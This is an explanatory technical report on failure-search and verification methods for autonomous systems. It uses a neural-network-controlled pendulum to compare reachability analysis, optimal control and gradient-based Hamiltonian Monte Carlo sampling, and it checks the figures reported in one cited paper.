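# What failure-search methods assume about an autonomous system, and how this limits safety validation

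## Failure search and what it can assume about a system

Safety validation is the process of checking that an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, an aircraft autopilot or a robot, works correctly and safely in its intended environment. Much of this work happens in simulation, because real-world tests can be dangerous while a system is still under development. Engineers vary the simulated conditions and look for ones under which the system fails. According to an overview by the Stanford AI Lab, these failures may come from programming errors, missing requirements or components that interact badly. Engineers can then fix the faults before deployment.

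Randomly varying the conditions finds few failures in a system that is already fairly safe, so researchers have developed many methods that direct the search. All of them rely on some knowledge of the system or access to it. One method needs the equations of motion, another needs to stop the simulator partway through a run and restart it, and another only needs a number at the end of each run. A method that assumes more can often search faster or support firmer conclusions, but it fits fewer real systems.

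### Notation

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) sets out a notation for the problem, which later papers have built on. The system under test is the autonomous system being validated, not the environment it acts in. A disturbance is anything the tester varies to provoke a failure, such as sensor noise, wind, or the behaviour of another driver. The tester chooses one disturbance for each time step, and the whole sequence x = [x₁, …, xₙ] is a disturbance trajectory. The disturbance model p(x) is a probability density describing how likely each trajectory is in operation. Engineers build it from expert knowledge or fit it to data.

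The dynamics function f turns a disturbance trajectory into the resulting states of system and environment together:

s = f(x)

One evaluation of f is a rollout, a simulated run from start to finish. Some methods need a finer form of access, in which the simulator takes a single step from a given state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ)

Many simulators offer s = f(x) and nothing more, because they always start from the beginning and run to the end.

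The safety requirement ψ specifies which state trajectories are acceptable, and a rollout with f(x) ∉ ψ is a failure. Corso and colleagues count only requirements that some bad event will never happen as safety requirements. A single recorded rollout can refute such a requirement, but not a requirement that some good event will eventually happen, since the event might still come after the recording stops.

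Engineers often write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. One example in the survey concerns two aircraft with horizontal separation h and vertical separation v, both in feet:

□[0,∞] ¬(h < 500 ∧ v < 100)

The formula means that, from now on, the aircraft are never less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. The box stands for "always", and the interval after it gives the period over which the statement must hold.

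Besides a pass or fail result, a formula like this gives each rollout a robustness, a number that measures how far the rollout was from violating the requirement. For the two aircraft, the calculation takes the larger of h − 500 and v − 100 at each moment, and then the smallest of those values over the whole flight. Suppose the aircraft are 700 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically at the worst moment. The robustness is then 200, because the horizontal distance alone is enough to meet the requirement. If the horizontal distance shrinks to 450 feet, the robustness falls to −50 and the requirement is violated.

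Robustness gives a search a quantity to minimize. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes the usual loop: generate a candidate input, run the system on it, compute the robustness, and repeat until the value is negative. Corso and colleagues point out that robustness is an imperfect guide because it can be non-smooth and variables with large magnitudes can dominate it. For example, if a requirement mixes an altitude in feet with a bank angle in radians, its robustness will depend almost entirely on the altitude unless someone rescales the two.

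### A pendulum as the running example

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) uses a test problem small enough to follow in full. A pendulum stands upright on its pivot, and a controller applies a torque to keep it there. The controller is a neural network with two layers of 32 neurons each, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) for a million time steps. It receives the pendulum's angle θ from the vertical and its angular velocity, and can apply at most 2 N m in either direction.

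The disturbance is a random external torque added to the controller's, drawn every 0.1 s for 5 s, so a disturbance trajectory is a list of 50 numbers. Each number comes from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with a spread of 0.1. (The paper calls this figure a variance but gives it in N m, the unit of a standard deviation. On either reading, a typical disturbance is far weaker than the controller's maximum torque.) The pendulum fails when it leans 0.5 rad, about 29 degrees, to either side. Beyond that angle, gravity pulls harder than the controller can push, so the pendulum falls whatever the network does.

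The robustness of a rollout is the smallest value of 0.5 − |θₜ| during the 5 s. A rollout whose largest lean is 0.1 rad has robustness 0.4, and one that reaches the threshold has robustness zero or below. The pendulum is useful because it contains a learned component inside a physical system, as a car or an aircraft does, and every quantity in it can be inspected. Delecki and colleagues note that the pendulum is not itself safety-critical.

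### Three tasks

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks.

Falsification is the search for any one disturbance trajectory that makes the system violate its requirement:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Any list of 50 torques that topples the pendulum counts as a failure, even a list of violent shoves that no real pendulum would receive. Falsification does not need p(x), but it does not show whether the failure matters in practice.

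Most-likely failure analysis uses the disturbance model to choose among the failures:

maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ

If the torques are independent and Gaussian, the logarithm of p(x) is a constant minus the sum of the squared torques, divided by twice the variance. The most likely failure is therefore the one that topples the pendulum with the smallest sum of squared torques. The survey describes how a search can look for it in two stages. The search first lowers the robustness until the rollout fails, then raises p(x) while keeping the rollout a failure.

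Failure probability estimation asks how often the system will fail in operation:

P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], with x drawn from p(x)

The symbol 1{…} equals one for a failure and zero otherwise, so the expectation is the long-run share of rollouts that fail. Estimating this share requires accounting for every failure. If a method finds the most likely way for the pendulum to fall but misses a second way that is nearly as likely, it answers most-likely failure analysis correctly and still gets the failure probability wrong.

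Delecki and colleagues target the closely related failure distribution, which is the disturbance model restricted to disturbance trajectories that cause failure. It is written p(x) · 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} / P(fail). Samples from it show an engineer what the failures look like and in what proportions they occur, whereas falsification methods, they argue, tend to settle on a single failure.

### Why random testing is slow

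The obvious method is to draw disturbance trajectories from p(x), run the simulator on each, and count the failures. It assumes very little and works when failures are common. But engineers usually validate systems they have already designed to be safe. If one rollout in a million fails, random testing needs a million rollouts on average to find the first failure. For the pendulum, that is 5 million simulated seconds, or about 58 days. A pendulum simulation runs much faster than real time, but a driving simulator that renders camera images may not.

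Long horizons make failures even harder to find by random sampling. A weak push at a single step does not make a competent controller fail, so a failure often takes a series of pushes that reinforce each other, which independent draws rarely produce. The chance that ten successive torques all point the same way is 1 in 512, even with no requirement on their strength. Trying every possibility is also impractical. Even if each torque could take only three values (left, none, right), the 50 steps would allow about 7 × 10²³ trajectories.

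A system can also have more than one failure mode, meaning a cluster of failures that come about in a similar way. The pendulum has at least two, since it can fall to either side. If it falls to the left a hundred times as often as to the right, random testing finds about a hundred left falls for every right fall. Directed searches tend to stay in one mode once they have found it. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives the same three obstacles of rarity, high dimension and multiple modes as the reason for training a generative model to produce the disturbances.

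### What a method may assume

To do better than random testing, a method has to exploit some property of the system. The table lists the most common assumptions in failure search, what each means for the pendulum, and a feature of real systems that violates it.

| Assumption | For the pendulum | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Known equations | The tester has the equation of motion and the weights of the network | Proprietary code, which the supplier delivers only in compiled form |
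| Usable gradients | The simulator also returns how the outcome changes with each of the 50 torques | Contact, such as a robot's foot striking the ground, which changes velocities in a jump |
| A visible Markov state | The tester can read the angle, the angular velocity and the time, and nothing else affects what follows except later torques | Memory in the controller, such as a filter that averages past readings |
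| Save and restore | The tester can store the simulation at 2 s and restart it from there with different torques | A proprietary module that offers no way to load its internal state |
| Exact repeatability | The same 50 torques always produce the same swing | Thread timing, when parts of a program finish in a different order on each run |
| All randomness contained in x | The 50 torques are the only element of chance | Camera input with simulated pixel noise from a separate random generator |
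| A known p(x) | The torques are independent and Gaussian, with a known spread | Other drivers, whose rare manoeuvres are too poorly recorded to carry a probability |
| Inputs that fit fixed numerical ranges | The input is 50 numbers, each between a lower and an upper limit | Camera input, where a new kind of object in the scene does not reduce to a few numbers |
| A graded and fairly smooth robustness | The margin to 0.5 rad shrinks gradually as the pushes grow | A requirement with only a yes or no, such as "the software does not crash" |
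| Few or simply shaped failure modes | The pendulum falls left or right, and each kind of fall forms one compact cluster | Dense traffic, where many road users can cause a collision in many unlike ways |
| A narrow set of starting conditions | Every rollout starts near upright and at rest | A car that its driver may switch to automatic at any speed and in any weather |

A simulator can be exactly repeatable even if x does not contain all of its randomness. If the simulator has its own hidden source of noise, the tester can make it repeatable by fixing the seed of its random number generator. The noise is still not part of x, however, so the search cannot vary it and p(x) does not account for it. A failure that depends on a particular seed will then look as if the torques alone caused it. Delecki and colleagues state that their disturbances determine all randomness in the simulation. Thread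 timing is harder to control than a random number generator, since there may be no seed to fix. Koopman (2016) listed non-deterministic algorithms among five major challenges in testing autonomous vehicles.

A Markov state is a description of the present moment that contains everything the future depends on, which can include more than is obvious. The pendulum in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) has three state variables, including elapsed time. Time is included because a pendulum leaning 0.4 rad is much less likely to fail the test with 0.1 s left than with 4 s left. If the controller keeps a memory of earlier readings, that memory is also part of the state. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures in ship simulations assembled from different suppliers'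 modules. Each module exposes its inputs and outputs but may hide the rest, so the search has to infer what it can about the hidden state from the history of observations.

Researchers often choose p(x) rather than measure it. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* draws torques for the continuous version of its pendulum from a Gaussian with a spread of 0.4, while Delecki and colleagues use 0.1. These figures do not conflict, because the two pendulums and their controllers also differ. But a failure probability holds only for the distribution used to compute it, so a tester with a real pendulum would have to measure the torques that act on it.

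Fixed numerical ranges are so common that papers seldom list them as an assumption. Researchers who build falsification tools compare them in a yearly competition, most recently in *ARCH-COMP 2026* (2026). *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021) describes input signals made of a set number of constant pieces, with a permitted range for each dimension. This turns a signal over time into a short list of bounded numbers, which suits standard optimisers well. It also excludes any failure that requires the input to change faster than the pieces allow.

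Delecki and colleagues criticize existing approaches for often covering only a small range of starting conditions. In principle, the tester can easily fix this by adding the starting angle and angular velocity to x and searching over 52 numbers instead of 50. For a car, the additions would include the road layout, the traffic and the weather, and the tester would need a probability for each combination.

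### What "black-box" leaves in place

Writers on safety validation usually sort methods by how much they use the system's internal workings. The survey defines a white-box system as one that engineers can describe analytically or specify in a formal modelling language. A system is a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and a grey box if it lies between the two. The label thus depends partly on the method. Corso and colleagues observe that engineers can verify properties of small neural networks from their weights but have to treat a network with millions or billions of parameters as a black box, even when every weight is available.

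Taken strictly, the black-box assumption gives up only known equations and the gradients that follow from them. Everything else in the table may still be in force, and the survey's own four families of black-box methods show how much that can be:

- Optimisation methods propose a whole disturbance trajectory and receive one safety value back. They need no access to the state, but they need that value to be informative, and the space they search grows exponentially with the number of time steps.
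- Path-planning methods build a trajectory piece by piece through the state space. Most need a visible state, and they need either exact replay of earlier segments or a simulator that can start from a state of the tester's choosing.
- Reinforcement learning trains a policy that picks the next disturbance from the current state. It copes with leftover randomness, and many versions need only to reset the simulator and step it forward. In its usual form it does assume a Markov state.
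- Importance sampling draws from a proposal distribution, under which failures are more common than under p(x), and reweights the results to estimate P(fail). It cannot do this without a known p(x).

Two methods may therefore both be called "black-box" and yet fit quite different simulators. Papers also define the term differently. *ARCH-COMP 2019* (Ernst et al., 2019) applies it to techniques that only observe a system's input and output in simulation. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) takes it to mean no knowledge of the autonomous system's design, and then uses the state of the environment to sample failures more efficiently, which the stricter definition would rule out. Delecki and colleagues mainly contrast black-box methods with those that use gradients, and the black-box baselines in their experiments are gradient-free samplers. Sitorus and colleagues add to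 the survey's definition that a supplier may conceal a model to protect proprietary information.

The most restrictive case in this literature may be an aircraft collision avoidance system that the Stanford AI Lab describes. The researchers who tested it had no access to the simulator's state and could influence a run only through the seed of its random number generator. They still found failures, using a tree search that always restarted from the beginning. The search depended on repeatability, because a seed identifies a failure only if it produces the same run again.

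The pendulum can be anywhere on this scale, depending on what the tester has. A tester with the equation of motion and the network's weights can treat it as a white box, while one with only a compiled file can only run it. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues announced for November 2026, places sampling methods and formal methods within one framework, and a tester can use both on a system this small. A tester who has the equations can also try to prove that no disturbance trajectory within stated limits makes the pendulum fall, which no number of rollouts can establish when torques are continuous.

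## The case for searching with known equations

No number of rollouts can prove the pendulum safe, because a failure could always lie between two trajectories that passed. The strongest reason to assume a known model is that its equations of motion let an analyst reason about a whole set of trajectories at once. Corso and colleagues note that formal verification, which uses mathematical reasoning about a model of the system, can find failures or prove that none exist.

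### Reachability analysis, step by step

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system could get into and checks whether any of them is a failure. For the pendulum, it runs as follows:

1. Choose a start set R₀, for example every state with an angle within 0.05 rad of upright and an angular velocity within 0.05 rad/s of zero.
2. Choose a limit for the disturbance at each step, for example the set X of torques between −0.5 and 0.5 N m.
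3. Propagate the whole set through one time step, under every torque in X. The result is Rₜ₊₁ = { f(s, x) : s in Rₜ, x in X }. The function f includes the controller, so the analysis also has to work out which torques the neural network could output anywhere in Rₜ.
4. Test whether the new set overlaps the failure set, which contains every state with |θ| ≥ 0.5 rad.
5. Repeat until 5 s have passed.

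If none of the 50 sets overlaps the failure set, no permitted series of torques topples the pendulum from any state in R₀. (Tools for continuous time also enclose the motion between steps, so that a brief excursion cannot slip through.)

The limit in step 2 matters because Gaussian torques are unbounded. If their standard deviation is 0.1 N m, the ±0.5 N m limit is five standard deviations, and the chance that any of the 50 torques falls outside it is about 3 in 100,000. A proof would therefore also show that the failure probability from any state in R₀ is no higher than that. A limit of three standard deviations would make the proof easier, but it would not cover the roughly 13% of disturbance trajectories that contain at least one torque outside the limit.

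For nonlinear systems, the exact sets usually have shapes that no program can store. Tools instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler shape that contains the exact set. If this larger shape does not overlap the failure set, neither does the exact set, and the proof holds. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never reach any of the states in the overlap.

The excess can grow quickly in a feedback loop. Suppose gravity accelerates the pendulum by 10θ and the controller by −15θ, with θ between −0.05 and 0.05. The total is −5θ, which lies within ±0.25. Bounding the two terms separately gives ±0.5 and ±0.75, which add up to ±1.25. This is five times too wide because it leaves out that the controller pushes back hardest when gravity pulls hardest. Over 50 steps, such errors can make the bounds useless. Modern tools therefore use shapes that keep track of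 how quantities depend on each other, and they split the start set into smaller pieces when the result is still too loose.

### Model checking and optimal control

Model checking applies a similar idea to a model with finitely many states. The program starts from the initial states, adds every state reachable in one transition, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. If none of the collected states is a failure, the model is safe for all time, not just for 5 s. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a version that assigns probabilities to the transitions. It also covers theorem proving for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches between modes, such as a car that changes from cruising to braking. Model checking and theorem proving can both prove that the model contains no violation, but they scale poorly, and applications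 often simplify the model or examine only part of the system.

Optimal control treats the disturbances as if they were controls and looks for the ones that cause a failure at the lowest cost. If the controlled pendulum responds almost linearly to small pushes, its lean after 5 s is h₁x₁ + … + h₅₀x₅₀, where hₜ is the final lean caused by a unit torque at step t. The most likely failure has the smallest sum of squared torques, and a standard calculation gives it directly:

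xₜ = 0.5 · hₜ / (h₁² + … + h₅₀²)

The formula puts the strongest pushes at the steps where they most affect the final lean, without any sampling. With a neural-network controller, the response is not linear, so solvers have to improve a trajectory repeatedly, sometimes by multiple shooting, which optimises short segments together. Such a solver may settle on a failure that is only the best among similar trajectories, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

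Hamilton–Jacobi reachability removes that weakness by working backwards from the end of the run. Let m(s) = 0.5 − |θ| be the margin in state s. At the last step, the value V of each state equals its margin. At every earlier step,

Vₜ(s) = min( m(s), min over x in X of Vₜ₊₁(f(s, x)) )

Vₜ(s) is the smallest margin that the permitted torques can force from state s onwards, so the system can fail from exactly those states where Vₜ(s) ≤ 0. One calculation covers every starting state. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) names this analysis as the basis of many verification techniques for traditional continuous controllers.

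### What the methods require and cost

Reachability analysis and optimal control both require explicit equations, and model checking requires an explicit list of states and transitions. To prove safety, a tester also needs limits on the disturbances. Optimal control can do without them, since p(x) already penalises large torques. The tester must also be able to bound the controller's output over a set of inputs, which is simple for a short formula, hard for a large network and generally impractical for a compiled file that the tester can only run.

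Few state variables are the fourth requirement, and the usual way of computing V shows why. The program stores V on a grid, and 100 points per state variable give these totals:

| System | State variables | Grid cells | One time step at a billion cells per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 10⁴ | 10 microseconds |
| Lander, with position and velocity in three dimensions | 6 | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
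| Aircraft model | 13 | 10²⁶ | 3 billion years |

These times are underestimates, because each cell also requires a search over the possible disturbances. Faster computers help little, since each extra state variable multiplies the work by 100.

Tools that propagate a single shape don't need the grid, and some handle a dozen state variables. But when the shape becomes too loose and the tool has to split the start set, the number of pieces can again grow exponentially with the number of variables.

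The reachability problem for hybrid systems is also undecidable in general, as Elimelech and colleagues point out, so no algorithm can give a correct answer for every system in finite time, however much computing power is available. This is because a hybrid system can simulate a computer. A continuous variable with the value 2⁻ⁿ can store the count n, one mode can halve the value to add one, another can double it to subtract one, and a switch that triggers at exactly 1 can test for zero. Two such counters are enough to run any program. An algorithm that always decided whether the system reaches a given state could then decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. A tool for general hybrid systems must therefore sometimes return "unknown" or run forever, although a proof for a particular car or aircraft may still be possible.

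### How far verification of neural-network controllers has come

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition that compares falsification tools, also has a category for neural networks in a closed loop, where the network's output controls the physical system and the resulting state becomes the network's next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The largest systems have 12 state variables, and no network has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

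| Benchmark | State variables | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | All four tools prove a safe distance for 5 s, in about 3 s or less |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 neurons | CORA proves the requirement in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach cannot |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 neurons | CORA needs 412 s and CROWN-Reach 135 s; JuliaReach cannot prove it |
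| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 neurons | All four tools prove it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 neurons | No tool proves it |

The quadrotor proofs handle a problem far too large for a grid, which would need 10²⁴ cells at 100 points per variable. Even so, CROWN-Reach had to divide the start set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a start set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions.

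Systems with few state variables can also be hard to verify. The docking spacecraft has four variables and linear dynamics, but its speed limit rises with its distance from the target, and both speed and distance are nonlinear functions of the state variables (square roots of sums of squares). Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to this nonlinear requirement. In the cart-pole benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart and acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, so a tool has to pass its sets through the network 500 times. CORA succeeded only with the start set reduced to 40% of its original width in every dimension. The navigation results are more encouraging, because they suggest that developers can train a controller to be easier to verify.

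Nearly all the uncertainty in these benchmarks lies in the starting state, whereas this report's pendulum faces a fresh disturbance at each step. The unicycle benchmark includes a small bounded error in the acceleration, but JuliaReach treats it as constant throughout the run. A proof for the quadrotor therefore covers a range of starting positions and velocities, but no gusts of wind. Progress has slowed. The 12 benchmarks are the same as in 2025, and the returning tools solved essentially the same instances, though JuliaReach became much faster on several.

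Researchers can attempt larger networks when they analyse the network alone, outside the control loop. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A typical task is to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. The benchmarks include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, though its inclusion does not mean that the tools can verify it. The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem. Even a successful proof about one network output does not show where a vehicle ends up after hundreds of outputs.

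The scoring rules of VNN-COMP also show a practical weakness of proofs. A tool earns 10 points for a correct result and loses 150 for an incorrect one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. There is no equally simple way to check a report that the network is safe, so a user has to trust that the tool has no bugs.

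### Known switching, unknown motion

For many products, the tester knows only some of the equations. A supplier may document when a driver-assistance system changes mode but not how the vehicle moves within each mode. *DryVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) presents a verification method for this case. The tester supplies a graph of the modes, with the time intervals in which each switch may occur, and a black-box simulator that produces the motion within a mode.

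DryVR runs the simulator from a number of starting states and learns how quickly neighbouring trajectories can separate. In its simplest form, the bound is

distance at time t ≤ K · e^(γt) · distance at the start

where K and γ are constants fitted to the runs. Suppose K is 2 and γ is 0.5 per second. Two runs that start within 0.1 m of each other are then at most 0.54 m apart after 2 s. One rollout, widened by this amount, encloses every run that starts within 0.1 m of it. The tool covers the start set with such neighbourhoods, tests the widened rollouts against the failure set, and uses more and smaller neighbourhoods where the answer is unclear. At a mode switch, it takes all the states possible during the switching interval as the next start set. The authors applied the method to automotive examples that include emergency braking and lane merging.

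This gives up much less than pure black-box testing does, since DryVR still accounts for every start in the set and every permitted switching time. But the guarantee is weaker than a proof from equations. The fitted bound holds for the sampled runs and, if there are enough of them, it holds with high probability for all but a small share of further runs drawn in the same way. Dangerous runs may fall in that small share. If the vehicle's software contains an undocumented threshold, two nearly identical starts on either side of it can lead to very different motion, and random samples may never include such a pair. The widened rollout would then be too narrow and could miss a real failure.

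### A proof about a model

The main objection to the white-box view is that a proof about a simplified model may not hold for the product. The competition benchmarks show how much the result can depend on the simplification. In the airplane benchmark, the mass, the main moments of inertia and gravity all equal 1, and a general force term absorbs the aerodynamics. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the rules let tools assume a fixed strategy. For one starting climb rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove the system safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but find a violation if the pilot always picks the worst one.

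A smaller modelling choice, whether the controller responds continuously or at intervals, changes the result for the competition's single pendulum, a different system from the running example. Three tools prove that the controller meets the requirement when it reads the state every 0.05 s and holds its output between readings. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only controllers that respond continuously. With the same network and equations of motion, immrax finds a starting state from which the pendulum does not enter the safe range in time. A valid proof about the wrong version would therefore lead a tester to a wrong conclusion about the machine.

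Defenders of verification can reply that its assumptions are at least written down. The theorem states the sampling interval, the start set and the limits on each disturbance, so another engineer can challenge them. A simulator also relies on assumptions, such as those about tyre friction or sensor delay, but they may be scattered through its code and not listed anywhere. The reply seems right, but only for the assumptions that someone thought to state. An effect missing from the equations is also missing from the theorem. The tester can check explicit assumptions against the product. If the proof for the pendulum assumes torques of up to 0.5 N m, a torque sensor on the real pivot can record whether that limit is ever exceeded.

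## The case for differentiating through the simulator

Reachability tools need every equation in a form they can bound, and they struggle beyond about a dozen state variables. A tester may instead have the source code of a simulator that is too complex to write as a short set of equations. If the programming framework supports it, the simulator can return both the outcome of a rollout and its gradient, which measures how much the outcome would change if each disturbance changed slightly. Researchers who build searches on gradients give up proofs in the hope of searching hundreds of dimensions.

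Automatic differentiation computes the gradient. A rollout is a long chain of elementary operations, each with a known derivative, and the software applies the chain rule through all of them. For the pendulum, let Aₖ be the effect of the state sₖ on the next state, including the controller's reaction, and let Bₜ be the effect of the torque xₜ on the state that follows it. The effect of xₜ on the final state is then

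∂s₅₁/∂xₜ = A₅₀ · A₄₉ · … · Aₜ₊₁ · Bₜ

The coefficients hₜ in the optimal-control formula are derivatives of this kind, but the formula is valid only if they are the same for every trajectory. Automatic differentiation recomputes them for each trajectory, so the controller can be a neural network.

The software works backwards from the end of the run and calculates the slopes for all 50 torques in one pass. The rollout and this pass together usually take a few times as long as the rollout alone. Estimating the slopes by changing one torque at a time would take 51 rollouts, and doing the same for a wind field described by 1,280 numbers would take 1,281.

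### Failure sampling as Bayesian inference

Besides the narrow range of starting conditions, Delecki and colleagues object to the restrictive assumptions of earlier methods. Some need a Markov state. The cross-entropy method repeatedly refits a proposal distribution to the most dangerous rollouts so far. It needs a family of distributions chosen in advance and may break down when failures form several clusters. Other samplers explore by a random walk or with hand-designed proposals, which works only in low-dimensional spaces.

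Their alternative treats the search as Bayesian inference, which updates a probability distribution in light of an observation. Updating the disturbance model p(x) on the observation that the rollout failed gives the failure distribution, which standard inference software can then sample.

A gradient-based sampler cannot use the failure condition as it stands. Every safe rollout has probability zero, so the slope gives no hint of which way failure lies, and at the boundary the probability jumps. Delecki and colleagues therefore replace the zero-or-one condition with a Gaussian on Δ(x), the distance to failure, which is zero for any rollout that fails. The sampler's target q(x) becomes

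log q(x) = log p(x) − Δ(x)² / (2ε) + constant

The variance ε sets how strongly the target penalises safe rollouts. A pendulum that never leans more than 0.1 rad has Δ = 0.4. With ε = 0.01, the Gaussian multiplies that rollout's weight by about 0.0003. With ε = 0.1, it multiplies the weight by only 0.45, and safe rollouts would far outnumber failures in the sample, since they are about 300 times as common on this pendulum. Delecki and colleagues found that values between 0.01 and 0.1 worked on their problems. The Gaussian is constant among failures, so it does not change their relative probabilities, and the tester can discard the safe rollouts afterwards.

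### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

To draw from this target, they use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an algorithm that borrows its rule of motion from physics. Picture −log q(x) as the height of a landscape over the 50-dimensional space of torques, with likely failures in the valleys. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start from some list of 50 torques.
2. Give this point a random push, with a separate random momentum in each of the 50 directions.
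3. Let the point slide over the landscape without friction. In each small step, the gradient changes the momentum and the momentum changes the torques. Every step takes one rollout with its backward pass.
4. After a number of steps, compare the total energy (height plus energy of motion) with its value at the start. Exact motion would leave it unchanged, so any difference comes from the finite step size. If the energy has risen by E, accept the new torques with probability e^(−E); if it has not risen, always accept them.
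5. Record the current torques, whether new or old, and go back to step 2.

A random walk in 50 dimensions has to take tiny steps, because almost any large random change makes the trajectory either safe or very unlikely. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses gradients to guide each move, so it can travel a long way and still end at a plausible failure. Delecki and colleagues use a variant called the No-U-Turn Sampler, which ends each move when the path starts to double back, so the tester does not have to choose the path's length.

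Such a chain of samples can stay in a single valley, for example the one where the pendulum falls left. Running many chains from different starting torques finds more failure modes, but the pooled samples may no longer contain them in the right proportions, because a chain that never leaves its valley contributes the same number of samples however unlikely that valley is.

The pendulum results suggest that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not sample failures in their true proportions. Random sampling does, and the failures it found had a mean log-likelihood of −18.4. Those found by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo averaged −24.7, so they were generally much less likely. Within that second group, falls to the positive side averaged −28.1 and falls to the negative side averaged −17.4, which implies that about two thirds were positive falls. If the same two averages hold for the random sample, only about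 a tenth of its failures were positive falls. An engineer could trust the search to show that both kinds of fall exist, but not to estimate how often each occurs.

### Three experiments

Delecki and colleagues tested the method on the pendulum, a car at a pedestrian crossing and a lunar lander. They compared it with random sampling and with Particle Gibbs, a sampler that needs no gradients. They ran Particle Gibbs with 1,000 parallel candidates ("particles").

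In the driving test, a car approaches one pedestrian under the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance. At each time step, the disturbance consists of errors in the pedestrian's measured position and velocity, plus the pedestrian's acceleration, each with two components. A collision is a failure, and Δ is the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. In the most likely collisions, the pedestrian walks almost normally and sensor noise causes errors in the car's estimates of distance or speed. The gradient-based search also found collisions caused by the pedestrian changing course, which neither baseline found. In some extreme ones, the car has already stopped and the pedestrian walks into it.

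The lander receives only noisy readings of its angular rate, horizontal speed and altitude. A Kalman filter estimates the lander's state for the controller by combining each new reading with its previous estimate. The disturbances are the errors in the readings, and a failure is a touchdown at more than 6 m/s. In the most likely failures, the altimeter first reads slightly low and then much too high, so the lander doesn't add thrust when it needs to. The visible state is not Markov because the filter has memory, but a search over whole rollouts doesn't need a Markov state, since the gradient already passes through the filter.

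| | Pendulum | Car and pedestrian | Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Hamiltonian chains | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Failure rate, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Failure rate, Particle Gibbs | 0.0002 | 0.17 | 0.00024 |
| Failure rate, random sampling | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.00003 |
| Minutes, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 22 | 40 | 375 |
| Minutes, Particle Gibbs | 27 | 40 | 810 |
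| Minutes, random sampling | 2 | 3 | 13 |

The paper gives the lander's sample count only for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The failure rates make the gradient method look somewhat better than it is, because each of its samples takes many rollouts and a random sample takes one. On the pendulum, it took 11 times as long per sample as random sampling. The failures were also fairly common for safety validation. Random sampling found about 30 pendulum failures in two minutes, so this experiment provides little evidence about systems that fail once in a million runs.

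The lander was harder because it had several isolated failure modes. The authors first ran a separate gradient-free optimiser, particle swarm optimisation, to find a starting point for each chain. The experiment with the rarest failures therefore did not rely on gradients alone.

Delecki and colleagues also report failures found per second, which would be the fairest comparison. This figure should equal the failure rate times the number of samples, divided by the time, but in several rows it does not:

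| | Method | Failures per second, as reported | As computed from the other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.0011 | 0.0012 |
| | Random sampling | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Car | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.0065 | 1.4 |
| | Random sampling | 0.85 | 0.056 |
| Lander | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| | Particle Gibbs | 0.000033 | 0.00015 |
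| | Random sampling | 0.17 | 0.0012 |

Rounded times can explain only small gaps. The largest are a factor of about 220 for Particle Gibbs on the car and about 150 for random sampling on the lander. The second may come from a different sample count. At a rate of 0.00003, 30,000 random samples would contain about one failure, yet the paper gives a spread for the failures' log-likelihoods, which takes at least two. There is no such explanation for the car, where all methods drew 20,000 samples. (In the same table, the highest log-likelihood for random sampling on the car is lower than the mean, which is impossible.)

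The gradient method is faster than random sampling by both columns, 2.4 to 9 times as fast by the reported one and 30 to 190 times as fast by the computed one. The comparison with Particle Gibbs on the car is unreliable, because the advantage is about 1,200-fold by one column and less than fivefold by the other. The paper's summary claim that the method finds failures 5 to 10 times faster than the baselines matches the reported column only for random sampling on the pendulum and the car.

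### What the method assumes in turn

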